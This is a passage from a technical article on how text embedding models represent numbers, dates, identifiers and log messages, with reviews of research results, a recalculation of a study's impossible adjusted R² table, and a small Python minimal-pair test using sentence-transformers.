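On the original integers, most models did much better on questions asking for a value above the threshold than on questions asking for one below it. GTE-Qwen2-7B got 67 per cent of the "above" questions right and 35 per cent of the "below" questions. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that the models are unevenly reliable, and warn against relying on them in medicine and finance.

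The words "above" and "below" made almost no difference to which number GTE-Qwen2-7B chose. The right answer is always the larger number on an "above" question and the smaller one on a "below" question. The model chose the larger number on 67 per cent of "above" questions. It got 35 per cent of "below" questions right, so it chose the larger number on the other 65 per cent. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the most accurate model on these integers, chose the larger number on 60 per cent of "above" questions and 53 per cent of "below" questions.

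SimCSE and a finance encoder, both based on BERT-sized networks, instead leaned slightly towards the smaller number. Whichever way a model leans, a search for "payments above 1,000" mostly finds payments, and the condition has little effect on which ones.

### Finance training, spelled-out numbers and less context

Training on financial text didn't help. Fin-E5, a version of E5-Mistral trained further on financial data, averages 54.0 per cent across the 18 formats, compared with 54.8 for the original model. Familiarity with financial vocabulary evidently doesn't enable a model to compare the amounts.

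Spelling the numbers out ("twenty-four" for 24), which replaces unusual digit tokens with words common in prose, helped a little. Deng and colleagues found gains of up to three points, but one commercial model lost two, and no model exceeded 57 per cent. So the splitting of numbers into tokens can explain only part of the failure.

They also tested whether a number's frequency in training text had an effect, using the length of its vector in the token table as a stand-in for frequency, and found no consistent effect. This test is hard to interpret because the 2025 version assumes that frequent tokens have short vectors, while the 2026 version assumes that they have long ones.

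To measure the influence of context, Deng and colleagues wrote one sentence about a shareholder's stake 1,000 times, changing only the stake, from 1 to 1,000, and embedded each version with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The similarity between neighbouring versions, such as those for 300 and 301, was close to 1. When they embedded the numbers alone, the similarities covered a much wider range. They conclude that the shared wording takes up most of the vector's capacity.

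A similarity near 1 between otherwise identical sentences with stakes of 300 and 301 is not a defect by itself, because the two amounts are almost the same. A better test would be whether the vector for the sentence with 300 is closer to the one with 301 than to the one with 3,000.

Accuracy on the questions is better evidence of how context affects the models. Deng and colleagues reduced each question to its bare comparison ("Which number is above 200?") and each answer to its number. All six LLM-based models improved by one to six points, while four of the five encoder-based models got slightly worse. Context therefore obscures some of what the LLM-based models compute, but even without it the best score was 57 per cent.

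### A table with impossible values

A model that answers "above 200" by cosine similarity must place the question near every larger value and away from every smaller one, which is hard to do with a single similarity score. Deng and colleagues also tested whether a prediction head can recover the number from an answer's vector. They trained a linear model on 70 per cent of the answers and tested it on the rest.

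Deng and colleagues report adjusted R². Ordinary R² never exceeds 1, and the adjustment penalizes using many inputs, so adjusted R² should not exceed 1 either, but every value in their table does. The highest is 4.98, for MiniLM, and several LLM-based models have 1.01. They treat higher values as better and conclude that numbers are easier to recover from encoder-based models, and that probing is a poor guide to performance on the questions.

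The formula shows what went wrong:

```
adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)
```

Here n is the number of test records and p is the number of inputs, which for these vectors is the number of dimensions. Thirty per cent of 1,000 records is 300, but the vectors have at least 384 dimensions. The term n − p − 1 is then negative, so the adjustment raises the score instead of lowering it, and worse predictions get higher adjusted values.

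The adjustment can be undone by solving for R²:

```
R² = 1 − (1 − adjusted R²) × (n − p − 1) / (n − 1)

MiniLM:              1 − (−3.98 × −85) / 299    = −0.13
4,096 dimensions:    1 − (−0.01 × −3,797) / 299 =  0.87
```

The last column below is a recalculation from the published values and does not appear in the study.

| Model | Dimensions | Published adjusted R² | Recalculated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
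| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Linq, SFR, E5-Mistral, NV-Embed-v2, Fin-E5 | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| MPNet | 768 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 768 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 4.98 | −0.13 |
| Finance encoder | 768 | 1.99 | −0.55 |

The recalculation reverses the original conclusion. The six LLM-based models average 0.82 on the probe and the five encoder-based models average 0.30, so the LLM-based models do better on both the probe and the questions. MiniLM had the highest published value, but after the recalculation it is one of two models that do worse than always guessing the average.

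The recalculation assumes that the test set had 300 records. There are two answers per question, so the set could have had 600, but the published values rule this out because, with 600 records and 384 dimensions, n − p − 1 would be positive and no adjusted R² could exceed 1. Rounding is a bigger concern for the largest models. A published 1.01 could be anything from 1.005 to 1.015, which gives an R² between 0.81 and 0.94, so the exact order of the models near the top of the table is uncertain.

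The difference between the two groups may also be partly due to the number of dimensions. A linear regression without a penalty on its weights tends to predict worst when it has about as many inputs as training records. This test had 700 training records, and four of the five encoder-based models have 768 dimensions. Deng and colleagues don't say whether they used a penalty. A fair comparison would use one, or compress all the vectors to the same size first.

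As of the March 2026 version, Deng and colleagues had not corrected the table and still drew the same conclusion from it.

### Values that a head can recover

The recalculated values fit with earlier research on what a trained head can extract from vectors. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to pick the largest of five nearby numbers from their vectors, then tested it on unseen numbers from the same range. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

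| Vectors | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ELMo (reads characters) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT (reads word pieces) | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Character network, random weights | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Character network, trained on the task | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

BERT does well on numbers up to 99 but falls behind even GloVe on larger ones. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because BERT splits numbers into word pieces, and two numbers of similar size can be split very differently. A character-based network with random weights beats every pre-trained model on the largest range, so access to individual digits mattered more here than language training. *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, a concurrent study of word vectors by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, also found that most models capture approximate magnitude.

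The results were much worse outside the training range. With training numbers up to 150 and test numbers from 151 to 180, accuracy with BERT's vectors fell to 0.11, which is below chance. Wallace and colleagues also trained a network to output the value itself from BERT's vectors, using numbers between −500 and 500. When tested on larger numbers, it mostly predicted values near 500. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection, because a head trained on payments of up to 500 might predict about 500 for a payment of 12,050, and the payment would not be flagged.

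Newer text generators store small integers much more precisely. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes linear probes that estimate a number's logarithm from a model's internal vectors. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) report that these probes followed the true value but were rarely exact. They replaced the linear probe with one based on sine waves and recovered the exact integer almost every time from the token tables of most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), a probe trained on one layer of a model also worked on its other layers.

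Waves can store a number the way the hands of a clock store the time. One hand might go round every 10 units, another every 100 and a third every 1,000. Together they identify any integer from 0 to 999. But if the similarity of two numbers is the average cosine of the angles between their hands, 120 and 130 score 0.94, while 120 and 125 score only 0.32, because the fastest hand points in opposite directions for 120 and 125. Real token vectors contain more than three waves, along with other information, but the example shows how a vector can contain an exact value and still give misleading distances.

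The experiments above used single tokens from text generators. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) tested commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI on numbers without surrounding text in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*. For positive decimals, a linear model recovered the value from the vectors with an R² of at least 0.96. However, the direction in which the vectors varied most accounted for only 3 to 29 per cent of their variance, and Davies and colleagues regard the rest as noise.

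The paper's standard for a good vector is strict. All the variation must lie along one straight line, so even a smooth curve through many dimensions would fail. The paper also doesn't state whether the linear model was tested on numbers it hadn't been trained on, which matters because a model with over a thousand inputs can fit a small training set perfectly. The most useful result for records is that when positive and negative integers were mixed, the main direction separated the two signs, and size was represented in other directions. The lowest R² for Google's model fell to 0.48 in this test. A log that records refunds as negative amounts would have the same mixture of signs.

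### Clinical measurements

A table of hospital measurements tests the same ability in a practical setting. Gao, Myers and colleagues (*When Raw Data Prevails*, 2024) first asked two language models about the normal ranges of 24 vital signs and laboratory tests, and physicians judged the answers good. The researchers then tested whether the models' vectors captured this knowledge.

The researchers wrote each patient's values as text, took the vectors from the language model's last layer, pooled them and trained ordinary classifiers on the result. The larger dataset covers 23,884 intensive care stays, with 104 measurements that change over time. Every AUROC in the table is for boosted trees.

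| Task | Raw values | Mistral-7B vectors | Llama 3 8B vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.920 | 0.842 | 0.856 |
| Death in hospital | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.769 | 0.724 | 0.704 |

On a smaller dataset of 660 patients whose condition was getting worse, logistic regression averaged 0.668 over three diagnoses with either the best vectors or the raw values. However, this comparison favours the vectors, because their score is the best of several text formats and pooling methods, picked after the results were known. Additional training data also improved the results from the raw values much more than those from the vectors, which helps explain why the raw values were clearly better on the larger dataset.

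As a control, Gao and colleagues included random vectors of the same size. These scored about 0.5 on average, so the language models' vectors did contain information about the patients. Random vectors are a weak control, though, and a copy of the language model with random weights would have been a better one. Using boosted trees on the larger dataset probably also put the vectors at a disadvantage, as it did in the experiments on regression and on Stanford's hospital records.

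Mistral and Llama are text generators that were not trained for embedding, and later results with dedicated embedding models were better. As the section on health records described, Qwen3-Embedding-8B nearly matched boosted trees trained on counts that included measured values. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that the model captured information from laboratory values in the raw text. But their ablation removed the test names along with the results, and the fact that a doctor ordered a test is itself informative. Deleting only the numbers would show how much the values contributed.

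### Encoders built for numbers

If the problem is how models represent numbers, one remedy is to change the representation. Kadlčík and colleagues describe an earlier method, xVal, that gives all numbers the same learned vector and multiplies it by the number's value. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* keeps the usual digit tokens and puts a special marker before them. A small learned function computes the marker's vector from the value, so 120.50 and 12050 would get different marker vectors even though they have the same digits.

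How the numbers are scaled matters in such designs. Wallace and colleagues tried using the number itself as a one-dimensional embedding, which should have made picking the largest number trivial, but it worked badly for large ranges. Taking the logarithm helped, but accuracy still fell from 0.99 for numbers up to 99 to 0.68 for numbers up to 9,999. A logarithm puts 120.50 and 12,050 far apart but 9,000 and 9,050 very close together.

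A frozen embedding model can't use a new marker because it has never learned what the marker's vector means. Ni notes that changes like adding a marker work well for models trained from scratch but often can't be applied to existing ones. Further training on varied numerical examples has been more reliable for existing models.

NumColBERT, an example from search, builds on ColBERT, which keeps one vector per token instead of pooling them. ColBERT matches each query token to the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarities to get a score. Fujimaki and Kato train a small gating network to recognise tokens that belong to a numerical condition and multiply their vectors by a learned factor. For a query of ten tokens, the factor can reach ten, enough to give the number as much weight as all the other words together. They also add a contrastive loss on the number tokens alone,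 and they leave the document index unchanged.

The test sentences came from news articles and medical records. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the list and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | News | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ColBERT, trained on numerical queries | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| QColBERT (scores numbers separately) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
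| DeepQuant (scores numbers separately) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

ColBERT without any training on numerical queries scored 0.30 on the news sentences. Ordinary training on suitable examples therefore accounts for 0.20 of the total gain, and the new components for 0.09. The training examples paired each query with sentences on the same subject whose values did not meet the query's condition. General embedding models are rarely trained on such pairs.

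It is less clear what the model learns from the extra loss, which worked at least as well when Fujimaki and Kato defined matches by unit alone as when they used the values. Training only on the financial data also made NumColBERT worse at general search. It scored 0.27 on a general benchmark where ColBERT scores 0.38, and mixing general queries into the training brought it back to 0.36.

### A minimal-pair test

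The results above vary so much with the model, the format and the surrounding text that a test on one's own records is more useful than any of them. Such a test can use minimal pairs, which are pairs of records that differ in only one respect. The following Python program creates 500 versions of the payment line and makes three altered copies of each: one with the amount multiplied by 100, one with 1 added to the amount, and one with a different user identifier.

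```
import numpy as np
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

model = SentenceTransformer("all-MiniLM-L6-v2")
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
text = "ERROR payment failed after 3 retries amount={:.2f} user={:04x}"

amount = rng.uniform(100, 500, 500).round(2)
user = rng.integers(0, 65536, 500)
new_user = rng.integers(0, 65536, 500)

def embed(amounts, users):
    lines = [text.format(float(a), int(u)) for a, u in zip(amounts, users)]
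    return model.encode(lines, normalize_embeddings=True)

base = embed(amount, user)

def distance(changed):
    return 1 - (base * changed).sum(axis=1)

large = distance(embed(amount * 100, user))
small = distance(embed(amount + 1, user))
other = distance(embed(amount, new_user))

print("large change beats small change:", (large > small).mean())
print("large change beats new user:", (large > other).mean())
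```

The first result is the share of lines for which the hundredfold change moves the vector further than the change of 1. A model that ignores size should score around 0.5, and with 500 lines, anything between about 0.46 and 0.54 is consistent with that. The second result compares the effect of changing the amount with the effect of changing a meaningless identifier. If it is close to 0, a search will sort payments by identifier before amount.

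A high first score can be misleading because 12050.00 has two more digits than 120.50, and the vectors may reflect only that difference in length. Changing one digit at a time avoids this problem. Changing 120.50 to 920.50 should move the vector further than changing it to 120.59, and neither change affects the number of digits. Writing the same value in two ways, such as 120.5 and 120.50, is also a useful test, since the vector should hardly move.

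An alarm depends on the size of the distance as well as the order. The hundredfold change has to move the line's vector further than the typical distance between a normal line of the same template and its nearest neighbour. Otherwise, no threshold can separate the change from everyday variation.

To find out whether a head could recover the amount, one can train a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the logarithm of the amount from the vector. This test needs several times as many training records as the vector has dimensions, and its score is the ordinary R² on records left out of training. Shuffling the amounts among the training records should bring R² down to about 0 or below. A second test is to train only on amounts under 500 and test on larger ones, since a head that fails there will miss the errors an alarm is supposed to catch.

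| Result | Sensible use of the vector |
|---|---|
| Large changes move the vector further than small ones and new identifiers | Search and alarms can reflect the amount, with thresholds set from the data |
| Distances fail, but the head recovers the amount | Train a head; don't rely on cosine similarity for this field |
| The head works only within the range of its training data | Check for extreme values with a separate rule on the number itself |
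| Distances and head both fail | Keep the amount as a numeric column |

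## Handling dates, times and identifiers

Software often writes times in the ISO 8601 format, which runs from the year down to the second and ends in "Z" for universal time. Take three such timestamps:

```
A   2026-12-05T23:59:58Z
B   2026-12-06T00:00:03Z
C   2025-12-05T23:59:58Z
```

A and B are five seconds apart and differ in seven characters. A and C are a year apart and differ in one. The simplified model from the earlier sections, with no attention and all distinct tokens at right angles, makes the same mistake. If the tokeniser separates the fields cleanly, each timestamp has 12 tokens, and the averaged vectors have these similarities:

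```
A and B    12 / √(16 × 18) = 0.71
A and C    15 / 16         = 0.94
```

A trained model could do better only if it learned that the first digits matter most, that seconds roll over after 59 and that months have different lengths, but contrastive training hardly rewards learning any of this.

### How tokenisers split dates

Many tokenisers don't separate the fields cleanly. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, scored tokenisers by how far they depart from a clean split into year, month and day:

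```
F = 0.10 × (fields broken up) + 0.10 × (separators lost)
  + 0.05 × (number of extra tokens) + 0.30 × θ
```

The first two terms are either 0 or 1, and θ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the token counts of the actual split and the clean split. For example, Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06. This breaks up the fields, which adds 0.10. None of the pieces match 10, 27 or 1606, so θ is 1, which adds 0.30. The total, F, is 0.40.

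| Tokeniser | Dates from 2010 to 2025 | Dates after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| OLMo | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2, Phi | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Current log lines belong in the last column. Qwen and Gemma, the model families behind Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, score badly because they split dates into single digits, although they always split a given format in the same places.

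Bhatia and colleagues gave ten text-generating models 6,500 questions about dates. The models recognised the same date in two formats 88 to 97 per cent of the time, but got only 24 to 65 per cent of date calculations right. Accuracy on unusual dates was up to ten points lower when the tokeniser fragmented them more heavily, but fragmentation doesn't explain the differences between model families. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 50 per cent, although Qwen's tokeniser fragments dates about twice as much.

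Language models internally reassemble dates that the tokenizer has split, and larger models do so in earlier layers. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), this splitting had a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa, but only −0.17 in English. A wrong year in a question also makes text generators less accurate, though not in proportion to the error. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), moving the year by five hurt accuracy less than moving it by one or ten, perhaps because events such as elections recur.

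None of this applies directly to embeddings, because a model may assemble a date correctly in its middle layers and still produce a pooled vector whose distance to other vectors barely depends on the date.

### What embedding models do with dates

In the simplest test, which uses years on their own, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) embedded every year from 1525 to 2524 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and models from OpenAI and Google. Their paper, *The Other Mind*, compares the cosine distances with three theoretical distances, which are the difference between the years' logarithms, the number of digits to change, and a logarithmic distance measured from 2025. These can disagree sharply. For example, turning 1999 into 2000 changes four digits, but turning it into 1899, a century earlier, changes only one. Li and colleagues conclude that the embeddings represent years non-linearly, so equal gaps in time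 don't correspond to equal distances.

Text embeddings can be used to order whole documents by date. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took vectors of early and late texts, subtracted one group from the other to get a time axis, and ranked the remaining texts by their cosine similarity to it. The method recovered a fairly accurate order for US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019. However, the topics of speeches and news indicate their period, so a model can order them without using any dates in the text. A log that repeats the same 16 templates every day lacks these topical clues.

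In *TEMPS*, Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026) tested searches whose right answer depends on time, such as who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. They point out that cosine similarity is the wrong kind of score for this, because it stays the same when the question and the passage are swapped. Depending on the task, a passage about one day in 2026 may suit a question about the whole year much better than a passage about the whole year suits a question about that day, or the reverse.

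Their alternative turns each time expression into a bell curve. Its mean μ is the middle of the period and its variance σ² is the squared number of days divided by 12. The score from the first period to the second is then:

```
D = ½ log(σ₂² / σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½
score = 1 / (1 + D)
```

For a day in the middle of 2026 and the year 2026, D is 5.4 and the score is 0.16. If the day and the year are swapped, D is about 66,600 and the score is practically 0. For a day in the middle of 2025 and the year 2026, the score is 0.08.

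Hassani and colleagues used about 60 million such scores to train TEMPS, a small network that takes a passage and its date as input. They added its output to the cosine similarity, with a weight chosen separately for each benchmark. As a control, they replaced the network with SUTime, a rule-based program that finds and interprets time expressions. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (at most 1).

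| Method | TimeQA | TempReason | TS-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.240 | 0.378 | 0.036 |
| SUTime alone | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.311 |
| MPNet | 0.301 | 0.496 | 0.390 |
| MPNet + TEMPS | 0.504 | 0.620 | 0.560 |
| MPNet + SUTime | 0.276 | 0.647 | 0.386 |
| E5 | 0.333 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
| E5 + TEMPS | 0.534 | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| E5 + SUTime | 0.306 | 0.659 | 0.760 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.406 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
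| Mistral + TEMPS | 0.536 | 0.632 | 0.824 |

TimeQA is the clearest test, because its candidate passages come from one article and differ mainly in the period they cover. On this dataset, SUTime by itself beats all the plain embedding models, including one with seven billion parameters.

The case for a learned time score over rules is weaker. On TempReason, the rules did better, and adding TEMPS pushed more of the right passages out of the top five for every model. On TimeQA, combining MPNet with SUTime gave a lower score than either alone. Hassani and colleagues attribute this to the rule-based representation of time, but SUTime scored 0.470 on its own, so its representation does contain useful information. The way they combined the two scores may be partly responsible.

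All of these experiments used years or prose. There seem to be no published tests of whether embedding models keep machine timestamps in order, produce similar vectors for the same moment written in two time zones, or distinguish timestamps a few seconds apart. TEMPS works in whole days, so it would treat A and B as a day apart. Readers can test a model on their own records with the minimal-pair program from the previous section, by replacing the amount with a timestamp and checking whether adding a year moves the vector further than adding five seconds that cross midnight.

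### Computing time outside the model

In most records, what matters is how long after some other event a thing happened, and that takes a subtraction:

```
elapsed = t − t_ref
feature = log(1 + elapsed in seconds)
```

The reference t_ref could be the previous log line, the last software release or a patient's admission. It must be known when the prediction is made, or the feature leaks the answer. The logarithm keeps long gaps from swamping short ones: five seconds becomes 1.8, an hour 8.2 and a year 17.3. Adding dates to hospital records didn't help Qwen3-Embedding-8B, probably partly because dates have to be subtracted to give elapsed time.

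The time of day needs a different treatment because it is circular. As plain hours, A is 23.9994 and B is 0.0008, almost a full day apart. Two waves put the hour h on a circle:

```
x = sin(2πh / 24)        y = cos(2πh / 24)
```

With the time of day encoded as a sine and a cosine, A becomes (−0.0001, 1.0000) and B becomes (0.0002, 1.0000), while noon is on the opposite side of the circle at (0, −1). Both values are necessary because 3:00 and 9:00 have the same sine. For weekdays, the period is 7 days instead of 24 hours. A linear head can turn the two values into only one smooth peak a day, so modeling a backup job that runs from 2:00 to 2:15 calls for boosted trees or a separate category for each hour.

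Separate calendar fields add facts that the timestamp string doesn't contain, such as that 5 December 2026 is a Saturday. Weekday, public holiday and end of month are easy to compute and often matter for payments or staffing. These fields depend on local time, but universal time is safer for ordering events from several machines.

If a search has a definite time range, a filter on the stored timestamp is exact:

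```
candidates = records with start ≤ t < end
result     = the k candidates with the highest cosine similarity
```

The order of filtering and vector search matters. If one record in a hundred falls within the range, a system that fetches the 100 nearest vectors before filtering will keep about one on average, even if thousands of suitable records exist.

### Identifiers and accidental likeness

A user ID, hash or IP address identifies one particular thing, so usually the only meaningful comparison between two of them is whether they match exactly. A text embedding model instead treats them as more similar when they share fragments. The IP addresses 10.0.12.5 and 10.0.5.12 belong to different machines, but if the tokeniser splits at the dots, they contain the same tokens, and the model can distinguish them only by position and context.

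Unrelated long identifiers share tokens by chance, which raises their similarity. A common type of hash has 64 characters drawn from 16 digits and letters. If a tokeniser split hashes into single characters, each hash would contain about four of each character, and two unrelated hashes would have a similarity of about 0.81 in the simplified model. If it split them into two-character pieces, of which 256 are possible, the similarity would fall to about 0.11. Real tokenisers produce pieces of mixed length, so the similarity due to chance varies from hash to hash.

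How much a partial match should count depends on the type of identifier:

| Identifier | What a partial match means | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | Usually nothing | Time since the user's last event |
| Cryptographic hash | Nothing, since a small change in a file changes the whole hash | Whether the hash has occurred before |
| IP address | A shared beginning can mean a shared network | The network part as its own field |
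| Error code | Often a shared family, such as server errors from 500 to 599 on the web | The code's description in words |

Error codes are the exception. An embedding model can help with them because manuals and forums explain the common ones. Writing out the description helps with the rest, as it does for medical codes.

A keyword index suits the others. It stores a list of the records that contain each term, so looking up "8f3a" returns exactly the records with that user. TF-IDF and BM25 give rare terms a high weight, which is unhelpful in a classifier's input but useful when someone searches for an ID. The index must store each identifier as one term, because splitting at dots would again confuse the two IP addresses.

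Direct tests on hashes, IP addresses or user IDs are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from searches of program code, where function names play a similar role. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compares embedding models with BM25 at finding the source files that belong to a described change. Embeddings led in nearly every repository when both methods used text chunks of the same size. When BM25 used its best chunk size, no embedding model kept a statistically significant lead.

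Two test queries show the difference. For "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which contains a function name, BM25 scored 1.00 and the embedding model 0.33. For "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which describes the behaviour in ordinary words, BM25 scored 0 and the embedding model 1.00.

### Which sets of records one vector can find

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, made a more general argument against relying on one vector per document. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be a query that returns exactly that set. Each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy:

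```
C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d
```

C(n, k) is the number of different sets. The proof first shows that queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. All the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so C(n, k) is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, sets of two need at least 12 dimensions, sets of ten need 52, sets of 100 need 425 and sets of 1,000 need 3,296. Only the last figure exceeds the size of common vectors, and it is misleading. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, derived the largest gap in scores possible in any number of dimensions, which is about 1/√k for sets of k documents in a large collection. For sets of 100 that is 0.1, but γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. No vector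 of any length can meet this requirement for sets of 100 or 1,000, so those two figures reflect the required gap more than a shortage of dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?". Each question has two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly every pair among 46 of the people. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the right answers into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. When they replaced the words in a smaller version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89 per cent and Qwen3-Embedding's by 39 per cent. BM25's weakness with synonyms matters little for identifiers, which have none.

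Several replies accept the failure on LIMIT but dispute the explanation. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions, or five for LIMIT, are enough if any gap will do, however small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for 50,000 documents and sets of two, this construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. But it also proves that nearly the best possible gap needs only k × log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, so the number of dimensions is unlikely to be the obstacle for small sets.

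S and colleagues replaced LIMIT's items with unrelated single-token nouns to test whether shared fragments caused the poor results. With all 48 items compressed into a single vector, the share of right answers in the top ten rose only from about 1 to 3 per cent. For a model that keeps one vector per token, the share in the top two rose from 27 to 96 per cent. Shared fragments therefore do cause confusion, but compressing the items into a single vector hides the wanted one even without them.

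Training on similar data has given conflicting results. Weller and colleagues reached at most 2.8 per cent recall in the top ten and ruled out unfamiliar data as the cause of the poor performance. S and colleagues reached about 40 per cent and concluded that unfamiliar data was a major cause. Weller and colleagues excluded every item in the test questions from the training set, while S and colleagues split the dataset at random. The stricter test, by Weller and colleagues, is closer to what happens when a new identifier appears after training. The extra training also lowered the model's score on a general search benchmark by more than 40 per cent.

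In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the query vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and computed, for each query, the vector that best separated the right documents from the rest. These computed vectors found over 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, whereas the models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. The 95 per cent figure is optimistic, because the calculation uses the right answers, which a real system doesn't have. On the LIMIT dataset, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8 per cent of the answers to new ones, while a model with one vector per token found 99.8 per cent.

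Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for some collections, a single vector must be exponentially larger than a set of token vectors to do the same job. However, token vectors take much more storage than a single vector of the usual size, and looking up an exact identifier needs no vectors. To find earlier problems similar to user 8f3a's failed payment, a system can filter for that user's records and rank only those by cosine similarity.

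## Encoding log messages and sequences of events

A log line can look harmless even when the lines around it show a fault, so most log anomaly detectors score groups of messages. They parse each message into a template and its values, or keep the raw text, and then turn each message into a vector. They then group the messages into windows and combine the vectors in each window into a score. Each step discards information, and later steps can't detect a fault that shows only in what was discarded.

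### Parsing messages into templates

A log parser separates the fixed wording of a message from its values. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (Le and Zhang, 2021) cites a benchmark of 13 parsers in which Drain was the most accurate.

Drain splits a message at spaces and sorts it through a tree of fixed depth. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses a depth of 4, at which the tree branches first on the number of tokens and then on the first token. Drain then compares the message, position by position, with each template stored at the end of that branch. If the share of identical tokens reaches a threshold (0.4 in that study), Drain assigns the message to the best-matching template and replaces each token that differs with a wildcard. Otherwise it creates a new template from the message.

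Take the payment message and a successful counterpart:

```
payment failed after 3 retries amount=120.50 user=8f3a
payment succeeded after 1 retries amount=80.00 user=77c1
```

Three of the seven tokens are the same, a share of 0.43, so Drain merges the two messages into "payment * after * retries * *", which omits the outcome. A threshold of 0.5 would keep them apart, but a threshold of 0.6 would also separate two failures that differ in all three values, because those share only four tokens, or 0.57.

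The same thing happens in real logs. Le and Zhang studied BGL, a log of 4.7 million messages from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. Drain reduced both the normal message "machine check enable" and the anomalous message "machine check interrupt" to "machine check *". It also made the opposite error of treating values as fixed wording, which produced about 80 per cent extra templates. When Le and Zhang corrected the BGL templates by hand, the F1 of two detectors rose by 25 and 29 per cent on average.

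A log parser's overall accuracy doesn't indicate how much its errors will hurt anomaly detection. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares two parsings of HDFS with nearly the same grouping accuracy, 0.37 and 0.40. DeepLog, a detector that learns to predict the next template, reached an F1 of 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other, because the two parsers parsed different messages correctly.

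Keeping the raw text avoids these errors, but it leaves in the identifiers and numbers. NeuralLog, Le and Zhang's detector, uses no parser and instead deletes every token that contains digits or special characters. The payment line would become roughly "error payment failed after retries amount user". This keeps the outcome but removes the amount, and it would also remove an exit code. Le and Zhang acknowledge that such values can matter.

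### Grouping messages into windows

In the HDFS log dataset, all the messages about one block of data form a session, and the labels apply to whole sessions. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that if a detector scores single lines instead, the normal lines in a faulty session also count as anomalies.

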